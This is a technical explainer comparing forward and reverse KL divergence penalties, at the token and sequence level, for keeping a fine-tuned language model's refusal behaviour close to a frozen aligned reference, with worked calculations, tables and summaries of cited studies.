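# Forward or reverse KL, per token or per sequence: choosing a divergence to keep a model near an aligned reference

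## What does it mean to hold a model near an aligned reference?

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, which makes it good at continuing text. Later stages, called alignment training, make it follow instructions and decline some of them. Many models are then fine-tuned on material for a particular use, such as medical questions or a company's own code. Fine-tuning can weaken behaviors learned in alignment training, even when nothing in the new material is harmful. One common precaution is to keep a frozen copy of the aligned model, the reference model, and penalize the model being trained, the student, for drifting away from it. The penalty is usually a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The designer has to choose which of its two directions to use, whether to apply it to single tokens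 or whole responses, and which text to compute it on.

### From next tokens to refusals

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in a prefix (the prompt plus whatever part of the response exists so far) and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Drawing one token, appending it and repeating the step produces a response. The probability of the whole response is therefore a product:

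P(response | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

If the three tokens of "I can't help" have probabilities 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 in their places, that opening has probability 0.684.

A model can refuse a prompt in many wordings, so its probability of refusing is the total probability of all responses that decline the request. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports a narrower quantity, the probability that a response opens as a refusal. This was between 0.52 and 0.92 in five aligned models and fell to between 0.03 and 0.07 after fine-tuning on harmful examples.

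A model can also answer safely without refusing. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), models fine-tuned on ordinary instructions complied with requests more often than they produced harmful text. A count of harmful answers is therefore only an indirect measure of how often a model still refuses.

### How harmless training wears refusals away

In the simplest case, fine-tuning minimises the negative log probability of the responses in a dataset. If the dataset contains only harmless questions and answers, the loss doesn't measure how the model responds to requests it should refuse. But the same weights determine its responses to both kinds of request, so an update can make the model more likely to answer every request without increasing the loss.

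Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that fine-tuning on ordinary data can make an aligned model less safe. They fine-tuned two aligned models for a single pass over Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions with helpful answers, and then gave each model 330 harmful instructions. The harmfulness rate, the share of replies that GPT-4 gave the worst grade on a five-point scale, rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes: forgetting of the alignment stage, and a tension between being helpful and being harmless.

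The effect persists in newer models. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on just 100 Alpaca examples, and its rate of unsafe answers on a benchmark of harmful requests rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. The training was aggressive, with five passes at a fairly high learning rate, and it also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by more than 13 points. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, the unsafe rate was 2.4% after training on 100 examples but 44.8% after training on 5,000.

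Guo and colleagues' findings about the fine-tuned model's internals bear on whether a penalty on output probabilities is a sensible remedy. On harmful prompts, the model's signal for refusal still rose through the layers, but its signal for complying now rose higher. Copying the aligned model's final-layer activations into the fine-tuned model, at the position where the response begins, restored 96.9% of refusal's original lead over compliance. So the fine-tuned model still had the information that a request was harmful. The damage was close to the output, where a divergence between output distributions would reflect it.

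A developer could instead mix example refusals into the fine-tuning data, but this only partly helped GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qi and colleagues still measured a harmfulness rate of 19.7% after adding 500 refusals to Alpaca, and adding 1,000 did no better. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives a reason to prefer a divergence. An example refusal raises the probability of one string of tokens, while the reference model supplies a full set of probabilities at every position, including how unlikely each unsafe continuation should be.

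### The divergence and its two directions

KL divergence takes two distributions over the same outcomes, P and Q, and averages the logarithm of their ratio. P supplies the weights in the average:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) · ln( P(a) / Q(a) ), summed over the outcomes a.

The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose that on some prompt the reference refuses with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.1, and that after fine-tuning the student does each half the time. Then:

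KL(reference ‖ student) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.368 nats

KL(student ‖ reference) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.511 nats

The KL divergence between the same two models is 0.368 nats in one direction and 0.511 in the other, and with other probabilities the larger direction can change. Forward KL, written KL(reference ‖ student), is an average over what the reference would produce, while reverse KL, written KL(student ‖ reference), is an average over what the student would produce. Researchers often call forward KL mode-covering, because it tends to spread the student over everything the reference does, and reverse KL mode-seeking, because it lets the student concentrate on part of that.

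*On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (Amos, 2026) and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) use the two names this way, with the reference fixed and the student free to move. Usage varies elsewhere. The "forward KL" in *CPGD* (2025) starts from the student's own previous version, so it doesn't involve an aligned reference. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) refers to teacher-to-student and student-to-teacher divergence, where the teacher is the fixed model. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses P for the model in training in one passage and for the fixed target in another. It is safer to check which distribution comes first than to rely on the name.

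### The objective and what it leaves open

Written generally, training with such a penalty minimises

task loss + β × (average divergence between student and reference).

The penalty weight β sets how much drift from the reference counts against the task loss. At β = 0 the student is trained on the task loss alone, and as β grows it stays closer to the frozen copy. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) adds this penalty to the usual dataset loss in supervised fine-tuning. With LoRA the frozen copy takes almost no extra memory, since switching the adapter off gives back the original model. In reinforcement learning, where the student writes responses and receives a reward for them, training maximises the reward minus β times the reverse KL to the reference. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues,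 2026) instead minimises the task loss while keeping the divergence under a limit fixed in advance.

Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, describes a drift away from the KL penalty in 2026, with the developers of the GLM-5 and Kimi K3 models training without any KL term to a reference. When his own group trained agents to operate a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe set β to zero.

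A designer who does want the penalty still has to define "average divergence", which includes choosing a direction and a unit of comparison. A token-level penalty compares the two models' next-token distributions at each position, treating the preceding text as given, and adds up the results. A sequence-level penalty compares their distributions over whole responses, so its gradient (the signal used to update the weights) also accounts for how each token affects the ones after it.

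Comparing the two models also requires choosing the text to compare them on, both the prompts and the partial responses that follow them. Kaczér and colleagues compute the divergence on the fine-tuning data itself. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* computes a forward KL on a separate set of alignment prompts. Yuan and colleagues also use a forward KL, but on general prompts that need not resemble the task. The reinforcement-learning version uses the task's prompts and the student's own partial responses. Text is called on-policy if it is sampled from the current student and off-policy if it comes from anywhere else, whether the reference, a dataset or another model.

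The direction of a KL divergence and the source of the text it is computed on can be chosen separately if the training software has access to both models. The software can then get their complete next-token probabilities at any prefix, whoever wrote it, and compute either direction there exactly. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) trains with forward KL on prefixes that the student wrote, among other combinations. Lambert teaches that the direction depends on where the samples come from. This holds when training uses only sampled responses, because a KL divergence is an average over its first distribution, so the samples have to come from that distribution.

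### Two ways for a refusal to be rare

The average divergence can stay small even when a model loses an important refusal, if few prompts call for it. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 asks for help making a nerve agent, and that the reference refuses 99% of the time. If fine-tuning cuts that to 1%, the divergence on this prompt is about 4.5 nats in either direction, which is very large, but it adds only 0.00045 nats to the average over all prompts. A slight change of tone that adds 0.01 nats on every prompt would count about twenty times as much. Switching between forward and reverse KL doesn't fix this, because the problem is how rarely such prompts appear. It helps to add more of them to the set on which the penalty is computed. If they made up half of that set, the lost refusal would add more than 2 nats to the average.

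Other refusals are rare because the reference seldom gives them, even to questions that users ask often. Asked about the safe dose of a common drug, for example, the reference may answer 95 times in 100 and decline the other five. Suppose that fine-tuning reduces the refusals from five in 100 to one in 1,000. Forward KL for this question is then 0.148 nats and reverse KL is 0.046, less than a third as much. The choice of direction matters a great deal here, and changing the mix of prompts can't replace it, because adding more questions of this kind would increase both divergences by the same factor.

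Actual refusals fall somewhere between these cases. The opening probabilities in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* show that an aligned model may be far from certain even on a harmful prompt. A refusal can also be rare in both ways at once.

The penalty preserves the reference's habits, good or bad, so it also cannot supply a refusal that the reference lacks. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, work through the extreme case for reverse KL. The penalty on a single response is β times ln(student's probability / reference's probability), which grows without limit as the reference's probability goes to zero. If the reference has almost lost some desirable behaviour, the penalty discourages the student from relearning it, and the student rarely samples that behaviour in the first place.

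### Near the reference, or near the new task's target

Many papers on forgetting use the words forward and reverse KL for something else, a divergence between the student and the ideal distribution for the new task. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, are the clearest example. Supervised fine-tuning on ideal answers minimises KL(target ‖ student), because its loss equals that divergence plus a constant. Reinforcement learning minimises KL(student ‖ target), and the derivation is worth following, since two different divergences turn up in it. It starts from the penalised reward

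J = average reward − β · KL(student ‖ reference),

with the student's initial version as the reference. The target is the reference reweighted towards high reward:

target(y) = reference(y) · exp( reward(y) / β ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and substituting gives

J = −β · KL(student ‖ target) + β · ln Z.

The penalty inside J is a reverse KL to the reference. Z does not depend on the student, so maximising J as a whole is the same as minimising the reverse KL to the target. If the reward favours complying, the target refuses less often than the reference, and so does a student that matches the target perfectly.

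This confusion can lead readers to misinterpret experiments. Chen and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning, which they treat as forward KL, caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, which they treat as reverse KL. This is not evidence that a forward KL penalty preserves an aligned model poorly, because the forward KL in their supervised runs pulled the student towards the new task, and nothing pulled it towards the old model. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured how far training had moved the model using KL(starting model ‖ fine-tuned model) on the new task's prompts, which is a forward KL to the reference. The smaller this divergence was, the less the model had forgotten, but their reinforcement-learning runs had no explicit KL penalty. The two findings are compatible, and neither establishes which direction of KL to use as a penalty.

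## How do forward and reverse KL penalise a lost refusal?

If the reference gives an outcome probability p and the student gives it probability q, that outcome contributes p ln(p/q) to the forward KL and q ln(q/p) to the reverse KL. When the student stops producing something the reference still produces, q approaches zero while p stays fixed. The forward term then grows without limit, while the reverse term approaches zero because q shrinks faster than the logarithm grows. When the student starts producing something the reference almost never does, p is close to zero and q is not, so the forward term is close to zero and the reverse term is large.

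Forward KL therefore penalises omissions heavily, while reverse KL does the same for additions. Yuan and colleagues chose forward KL for this reason, since the main worry in fine-tuning is usually that a model forgets what it could do. But a refusal and a compliant answer compete for the same probability, so a student that stops refusing also starts complying. Forward KL mostly penalises the missing refusal, and reverse KL the new compliance. Which penalty is larger depends on how common refusal and compliance each were in the reference.

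### Covering modes and seeking them

The terms mode-covering and mode-seeking describe how the student approximates the reference when it cannot match it exactly. *Divergence measures and message passing* (Minka, 2005) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Two coins always land the same way up, both heads with probability 3/4 and both tails with probability 1/4. The model has to treat the coins as independent, so it cannot represent the link between them.

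Under forward KL, the best independent model gives each coin a 3/4 chance of heads. It covers both real outcomes, producing two heads 9 times in 16 and two tails once in 16. The other 6 times in 16, it produces one head and one tail, which the target never does. Under reverse KL, any chance of a mismatched pair makes the divergence infinite, so the best independent model always produces two heads. It has lost the two-tails outcome completely, but its divergence is only ln(4/3), or 0.288 nats. Minka calls this behaviour zero-forcing because the model's probability must be zero wherever the target's is.

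The price of dropping something under reverse KL has a simple formula. Suppose the student abandons a group of responses to which the reference gives total probability m. The cheapest way to do so is to scale up all the others in proportion. Every remaining response is then 1/(1 − m) times as likely as before, so

reverse KL = ln( 1 / (1 − m) ).

If the model drops a response to which the reference gives a small probability m, the reverse KL is roughly m. It is 0.051 nats for a response that the reference gives 5% of the time, and 4.6 nats for one that it gives 99% of the time. The forward KL is infinite in both cases.

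These labels describe tendencies and can fail. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) shows in a preliminary experiment that a single bell curve fitted to a mixture of two by minimising reverse KL can spread across both peaks and the valley between them. If a student can reproduce the reference perfectly and no task pulls it elsewhere, both directions have the same best solution. The choice of direction can also leave the student's text more or less varied than the reference's, which matters mainly in distillation.

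### Two outcomes, refuse or comply

The simplest useful model of refusals has two outcomes, refusing and answering. It leaves out partial answers, but the probabilities are realistic. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sampled 20 responses to each of 876 harmful prompts, across four temperatures (settings for how random the sampling is). For Llama 3.1 8B, all 20 responses received the same verdict on 68% of the prompts. The verdicts varied on the rest. For example, one request for copyrighted content drew two refusals, 11 partial answers and seven full ones.

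Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, can also make a refusal look more certain than it is. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, took prompts that seven models refused under greedy decoding and sampled ten responses to each at a high temperature. Depending on the model, between 14.5% and 38.2% of those prompts produced at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal. In the two-outcome model, greedy decoding would show no change while the probability of refusing fell from 99% to 51%.

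The table below covers two references, one that refuses 99% of the time and one that refuses 5% of the time, with the student's refusal rate falling from each starting point. The last two columns give the gradient on the refusal logit, which is the student's raw score for refusing before it converts scores into probabilities. A negative gradient means training on the penalty raises this score.

| Reference refuses | Student refuses | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward gradient | Reverse gradient |
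|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 0.071 | 0.144 | −0.090 | −0.216 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.637 | 1.614 | −0.490 | −1.149 |
| 99% | 10% | 2.225 | 3.821 | −0.890 | −0.611 |
| 99% | 1% | 4.503 | 4.503 | −0.980 | −0.091 |
| 99% | 0.01% | 9.062 | 4.604 | −0.990 | −0.0014 |
| 5% | 1% | 0.041 | 0.025 | −0.040 | −0.016 |
| 5% | 0.01% | 0.262 | 0.051 | −0.050 | −0.0006 |

Take the near-certain refusal first. When the student has slipped to refusing half the time, reverse KL is about two and a half times as large as forward KL. The reference complied only once in 100, so the student now complies 50 times as often, and reverse KL weights that ratio by the student's own 50%:

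forward KL = 0.99 ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.5) = 0.676 − 0.039 = 0.637

reverse KL = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01) = −0.342 + 1.956 = 1.614

Forward and reverse KL are equal when the student refuses 1% of the time, because the student's probabilities are then the reference's swapped. As the refusal rate falls further, forward KL keeps rising, while reverse KL levels off just above 4.6 nats, the logarithm of 100. *Divergence-Routed On-Policy Distillation for Language Models* (2026) gives the general upper bound on reverse KL, which is the logarithm of one over the reference's smallest probability.

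If the reference refuses 5% of the time, the ceiling on reverse KL is ln 20, or about 3 nats, but the student would reach it only by always refusing. Losing the refusals raises reverse KL to at most 0.051 nats. Forward KL is five times as large when refusals have fallen to one in 10,000 responses, and it keeps growing as they become rarer.

### How hard each direction pulls

A large divergence doesn't guarantee a strong correction. Training responds to the gradient, the rate at which the penalty changes as the student's scores change. A language model turns its logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the total. Raising one outcome's logit z therefore raises that outcome's log probability by (1 − q) per unit and lowers every other outcome's log probability by q per unit. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) works through what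 follows from this at a fixed prefix. For the forward KL, only ln q depends on the student, and averaging its change over the reference gives

gradient of forward KL = q − p.

In the reverse KL, the weights in the average depend on the student as well, which leads to

gradient of reverse KL = q × ( ln(q/p) − KL(student ‖ reference) ).

The second formula has a factor of q in front, so the reverse gradient approaches zero as the student's probability of refusing goes to zero. The forward gradient instead approaches −p, close to its full strength. If the reference refuses 99% of the time and the student refuses once in 10,000 times, the forward gradient is about 700 times as large as the reverse one. Reverse KL is then near its maximum, and small changes in the student's refusal rate barely affect the penalty.

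At 50% the order is the other way round, and with only two outcomes there is a neat reason for it. The reverse gradient simplifies to

q(1 − q) × (student's log-odds of refusing − reference's log-odds of refusing),

where the log-odds are ln(q/(1 − q)) for the student and ln(p/(1 − p)) for the reference. The forward gradient contains the same gap in log-odds, but multiplies it by the average of q(1 − q) along the path between the two models. The quantity q(1 − q) is largest at 50% and tiny near 0% and 100%. A student that has slipped from 99% to 50% is at the peak, so its current value is well above the average for the path, and reverse KL pulls harder. With a 99% reference this remains true until refusals fall to about 16%. A refusal that starts at 5% has no peak to cross on the way down. The current value is always below the average, so the reverse gradient is the weaker one throughout.

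When a student starts to lose a dominant refusal, reverse KL corrects the student more strongly than forward KL at the same penalty weight. The common claim that forward KL protects rare behaviour is wrong in this case, but it holds for a minority answer and for a dominant refusal that the student has already mostly lost. The nerve-agent refusal is a dominant response to a rare prompt.

As a rough calculation, suppose that fine-tuning on unrelated material pushes the refusal logit down with a constant force, through the weights that all prompts share, and that the penalty pushes back. If the reference refuses a prompt 99% of the time and the force is half of β, the refusal rate settles at 49% under forward KL and at about 80% under reverse KL. If the reference refuses only 5% of the time and the force is 0.03β, forward KL holds the rate at 2%, but reverse KL can push back with at most about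 0.019β, so the rate falls towards zero.

In the first of these examples, reverse KL also has a threshold below which refusals don't recover. Under the same force of half of β, a student whose refusals have fallen below about 8% will keep losing them, because the pull towards the reference weakens as they decline. Forward KL would bring the same student back up to 49%. Real training forces vary from step to step, and a reward for complying would weaken as refusals ran out, so the balance under a reward is different.

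### What happens when the student has to learn an unlikely token

Cho, Jeon and Choo (2026) demonstrate the vanishing gradient in *Adaptive-Policy Distillation*. They gave a frozen model, the teacher, a made-up document containing 64 random codes. The student was the same model without the document, and was trained to recite the codes by matching the teacher's next-token probabilities. Because the codes were random, the student initially assigned low probability to the correct symbols.

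In the easiest setting Cho and colleagues plot, both runs with forward KL reached their best accuracy within 100 training steps, while both runs with reverse KL were still improving at step 400. They then drew the codes from larger alphabets, which made each correct symbol less likely under the student. Students trained with forward KL still learned the codes, but those trained with reverse KL increasingly failed to. Whether the student or the teacher had written the training text made little difference in that comparison, which suggests that the direction of the KL caused the gap.

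This is good evidence about recovering a lost refusal, because such a student also gives the right tokens very little probability. It is weaker evidence about preventing the loss, because a student that starts as a copy of the reference has the reference's refusals, and reverse KL can act on them while they are still common.

Forward KL may also be better for recovering refusals because, as Howard and colleagues note, a few tokens are usually enough to tell whether a model is refusing. In the experiments of *LEAF-OPD* (2026), forward KL did better when the teacher's useful guidance was confined to the early tokens. The paper suggests the vanishing gradient of reverse KL as a possible explanation.

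With a full vocabulary, the reverse KL gradient lowers a token's logit only if the token's ln(q/p) is greater than the whole reverse KL at that position. Suppose the student has doubled the probability of an unwanted opening, so its log ratio is 0.69, and other changes have brought the reverse KL there to 1.6 nats. The penalty then raises the logit of the unwanted opening further, because 0.69 is less than 1.6. Forward KL lowers the logit of any token that the student overproduces, however large the other changes are.

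### When the software estimates the divergence from samples

These gradients assume that the software adds up the divergence over every possible token. Many reinforcement-learning programs save effort by estimating it from the tokens the student happened to sample, and the choice of estimator can change the direction in effect. Amos compares three common ones. The plainest is the log ratio ln(q/p) of the sampled token. Its average is exactly the reverse KL, yet if the program differentiates it directly, the average gradient is zero and the penalty does nothing. Half the squared log ratio gives the correct reverse gradient on average. The third estimator is

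ln(q/p) + p/q − 1,

which DeepSeekMath, a project that trained a mathematical model by reinforcement learning, used as its penalty. Its average value is the reverse KL, but its average gradient when differentiated directly is that of the forward KL.

So a designer could choose reverse KL and unknowingly train with the forward gradient. Even that wouldn't reliably restore a lost refusal. If the student refuses once in 10,000 samples and the reference refuses 99% of the time, the gradient from the one refusal is about 9,900 in size, and the other 9,999 samples contribute almost nothing. The gradient is correct on average, but a training run that never samples the refusal never receives that correction.

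### Close to the reference, the directions agree

A student that starts as an exact copy has zero divergence and zero gradient in both directions. The two remain nearly the same for a while afterwards. To see why, let s = ln(q/p) be the log ratio for an outcome. The student's probabilities add up to one, so the average of eˢ over the reference's outcomes is also one. Adding terms that average to zero then gives two expressions, both averaged over the reference:

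forward KL = average of (eˢ − 1 − s) = average of (s²/2 + s³/6 + …)

reverse KL = average of (s·eˢ − eˢ + 1) = average of (s²/2 + s³/3 + …)

When every s is small, the squared terms dominate and they are identical. For a small change Δ in the model's weights, s is approximately Δ multiplied by the gradient of the reference's log probability. The average of s² is then ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher information matrix, a table of how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to each pair of weights. Hence

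forward KL ≈ reverse KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ.

ΔᵀFΔ is the squared Fisher length of the update. Fisher length measures a change in the weights by how much it alters the model's behaviour. Yuan and colleagues use this equivalence to compare fine-tuning methods on one scale, and note that it holds around the fixed reference. A method that limits the KL between one training step and the next recomputes F each time, so equal steps need not add up to equal distances from the original model.

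For refusals, the range over which forward and reverse KL nearly agree can be very small. If a 99% refusal rate slips to 98.9%, forward KL is 0.000047 nats and reverse KL is 0.000049. At 98% they are 0.0031 and 0.0039, about a quarter apart, and the squared approximation gives only 0.0025. The student now complies twice as often as the reference, which is not a small log ratio. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, state the exact condition for agreement: the log ratio has to be small on every token, which a small average KL does not guarantee. When Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B for translation, the average forward KL from the original ranged from 0.05 to 0.32 depending on the method, but these averages don't show whether the log ratios on refusals stayed small.

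The cubic terms also show which divergence is larger when the two first start to differ. It is reverse KL if the log ratios largest in magnitude are positive, as when a rare compliance becomes more common, and forward KL if they are negative, as when a rare refusal becomes rarer.

When the model is very close to the reference, rounding errors can matter more than the choice between forward and reverse KL. Amos shows that standard code computes the divergence by subtracting almost equal numbers, so the computed gradient can be zero when the true gradient is small, or nonzero when the two models are identical. Amos tested the arithmetic on small examples and did not measure the effect on training a language model.

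### A bounded compromise

Designers who want something between the two directions often use the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares each model with a mixture of both:

JS = λ · KL(reference ‖ M) + (1 − λ) · KL(student ‖ M), where M = λ · reference + (1 − λ) · student.

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. The ordinary version sets it to one half, which *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) describes as a compromise between mode-covering and mode-seeking. The mixture always includes a share of each model, so neither ratio can become infinite, and the ordinary version never exceeds ln 2, or 0.693 nats. According to Zucchet and Linderman, the divergence divided by λ approaches the forward KL as λ approaches 0, and the divergence divided by 1 − λ approaches the reverse KL as λ approaches 1.

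The bound steadies training, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence is still poor at recovering refusals. Its gradient, which Amos derives, has the same factor of q as the reverse KL's. When the reference refuses 99% of the time and the student once in 10,000 times, the ordinary version (λ = 1/2) is 0.665 nats, near its maximum, yet its gradient on the refusal logit is about −0.0005, a third of the reverse KL's. A small λ helps if the loss is also divided by λ, because the gradient then stays close to the forward KL's until the student's probability of refusing falls to around λ times the reference's. Near the reference, the undivided divergence is only λ(1 − λ) times either KL, so the ordinary version needs a penalty weight β four times as large to resist a small drift equally.

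## How much refusal survives when a reward favours complying?

When the push towards complying comes from a reward, the point where reward and penalty balance can be solved exactly. Suppose that a reward model, trained on users' ratings of helpfulness, gives every compliant answer to some prompt a score of 1 and every refusal a score of 0. Training looks for the student that maximises

average reward − β × (divergence between student and reference).

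How often that student refuses depends on how often the reference refuses, the choice of divergence, and the size of β relative to the reward gap.

### The best student under each penalty

Under reverse KL, the best student is the reweighted reference already derived:

best(y) = reference(y) · exp( reward(y) / β ) / Z.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive the counterpart for forward KL. Moving a little probability onto a response y changes the objective at the rate reward(y) + β · reference(y)/student(y). At the optimum this rate is the same for every response, because otherwise shifting probability from a low-rate response to a high-rate one would raise the total. If Λ is the shared rate, then

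best(y) = β · reference(y) / ( Λ − reward(y) ).

The probabilities have to add up to one, and that fixes Λ. Λ must be larger than the highest reward, or some probability would be negative. As Λ rises from there, the sum of the probabilities falls steadily from infinity towards zero, so it equals one at exactly one value of Λ.

Take a reference that refuses 99% of the time, with β = 0.1. Its odds of refusing are 99 to 1, and under reverse KL the reward multiplies them by e⁻¹⁰:

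odds of refusing = 99 × 0.0000454 ≈ 0.0045, a refusal rate of 0.45%.

Under forward KL, Λ solves

0.1 × 0.99/Λ + 0.1 × 0.01/(Λ − 1) = 1,

which gives Λ ≈ 1.001 and a refusal rate of 0.099/1.001, or 9.9%. At β = 1 the order is the other way round. Reverse KL leaves 97% of responses as refusals, while forward KL, with Λ = 1.1, leaves 90%.

| β (reward gap of 1) | Reverse KL, reference refuses 99% | Forward KL, reference refuses 99% | Reverse KL, reference refuses 5% | Forward KL, reference refuses 5% |
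|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.3% | 90.0% | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 93.1% | 49.0% | 0.71% | 1.7% |
| 0.3 | 77.9% | 29.6% | 0.19% | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 40.0% | 19.8% | 0.035% | 0.84% |
| 0.1 | 0.45% | 9.9% | 0.0002% | 0.46% |
| 0.01 | practically 0 | 0.99% | practically 0 | 0.05% |

The ranking flips because the reward enters the reverse KL formula through an exponential and the forward KL formula through a division. Under reverse KL, refusal starts with a lead of ln 99, or 4.6 nats, and the reward reduces this lead by 1/β nats. Most refusals survive while 1/β is well below 4.6. As 1/β rises past 4.6, the refusal rate falls quickly, from 78% at β = 0.3 to under 0.5% at β = 0.1. Under forward KL, the decline is more gradual. For small β, Λ is close to 1 and the refusal rate is close to 0.99β, so halving β halves the refusals. But refusals start to disappear at much larger β, and half are gone by β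 = 0.5.

The two directions give the same result at β ≈ 0.16, where both leave a refusal rate of about 16%. Their gradients are equally strong at that rate, because at the optimum the penalty's gradient cancels the reward's. The direction with the stronger gradient at a given refusal rate can therefore hold the student there with a smaller β, which is also why forward KL keeps more of the 5% refusal at every β.

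### Working back from a refusal rate to β

A designer would normally start from the refusal rate to be preserved. If the reference refuses with probability p, the target rate is q and complying earns Δ more than refusing, the formulas invert to

reverse KL: β = Δ / ( log-odds of p − log-odds of q )

forward KL: β = Δ · q(1 − q) / (p − q).

If the reference model refuses 99% of the time, keeping refusal at 90% requires β = 0.42 with reverse KL and β = 1 with forward KL. Keeping it at 50% requires 0.22 and 0.51. For rewards that only mark answers right or wrong, Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, similarly suggests choosing a target success rate and computing β from it, since β itself is hard to interpret.

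Forward KL preserves more refusals than reverse KL only where most refusals are already lost. For a request about a nerve agent, a student that refuses 9.9% of the time is hardly safer than one that refuses 0.45% of the time, since both will usually answer on the first attempt. Later training could still reinforce the remaining refusals.

These figures depend heavily on how firmly the reference refuses. Suppose it complies once in a million responses and β is again 0.1. Reverse KL now leaves a refusal rate of 98%, because the reference favours refusal by 13.8 nats and the reward offsets only 10. Forward KL leaves 10%, and since Λ is always above 1 here, it can't leave more than β however firm the reference was. GX-Chen and colleagues prove the limiting case, in which forward KL can move probability onto a response that the reference never gives, provided its reward is higher than that of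 any response the reference does give. With β = 0.1 and a gap of 1, that response would receive 90% of the probability. Reverse KL would be infinite for any model that gave that response a nonzero probability.

At β = 0.1, reverse KL preserves more refusals than forward KL when the reference complies in fewer than about 1 in 2,450 responses. Few measurements are precise enough to show whether a prompt falls below that threshold. Larsen's 20 responses per prompt, for instance, are too few to distinguish a 99% refusal rate from a 99.999% one.

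### The direction only selects a family of targets

GX-Chen and colleagues argue from the two formulas that the optimum itself is what matters for a flexible student, because mode-seeking and mode-covering arise only when a student cannot match its target. The KL direction selects one of two families of target distributions, and the reward, the reference and β determine which member of that family is the target. Both families contain collapsed distributions.

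They also show that adding a forward KL penalty to a reward doesn't turn training into forward KL minimisation. The reverse KL objective has a fixed target, but they prove that the forward KL objective doesn't unless the reward is constant, because any candidate target changes as the student changes. A forward KL penalty added to a reward therefore need not produce the covering behaviour that people expect from forward KL.

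For reverse KL, the odds between any two responses a and b at the optimum follow

ln( best(a)/best(b) ) = ln( reference(a)/reference(b) ) + ( reward(a) − reward(b) )/β.

With reverse KL at β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one of two responses that are equally likely under the reference more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. With the same numbers, forward KL leaves the lower-reward response a probability of about 0.5%, which is less extreme but still not what many people would call coverage.

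Under a reverse KL penalty, the probability of refusal can stay above zero but be far too small to matter. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference gives every action some probability, so does the best policy under this penalty, and it concludes that the policy cannot collapse. The proof is sound, but in the earlier example, where the reference refuses 99% of the time and β = 0.01, the best policy refuses with a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴².

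When two responses receive the same reward, the optimum keeps them in the reference's proportions, for any β and either direction of KL. A reward that scores an appropriate refusal as highly as an answer would therefore leave the optimum's refusal rate unchanged. To counter lost diversity, GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards rather than the divergence, adding a bonus to responses that are above a quality threshold but less likely under the reference. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise traces the pressure to collapse to the reward objective, which the KL penalty only opposes. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a last-resort hedge that limits the damage from a faulty reward without repairing it. A reward that favours complying with a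 dangerous request is faulty in this sense.

### How large a reward gap defeats the penalty

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove that a fixed penalty can always be overwhelmed. Their subject is the loss of alternative reasoning strategies, where a strategy is a group of responses that training strengthens or weakens together. Let ν be the reference's probability for the best-rewarded strategy, and Δ the gap between its reward and the next best. Their third theorem says that the optimum puts at least 1 − ε of its probability on that one strategy whenever Δ/β reaches

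reverse KL: ln( (1 − ν)(1 − ε) / (νε) )

forward KL: (1 − ν)/ε

Jensen–Shannon: (ln 2)/ε.

The same algebra applies when the two strategies are complying and refusing. If the reference refuses 99% of the time, ν is 0.01, and setting ε to 0.01 gives the point at which refusals fall to 1%. To reach that point, the reward gap in favour of complying must be 9.2β under reverse KL, 99β under forward KL and 69β under Jensen–Shannon. With a reward gap of 1, the corresponding values of β are 0.109, 0.010 and 0.014.

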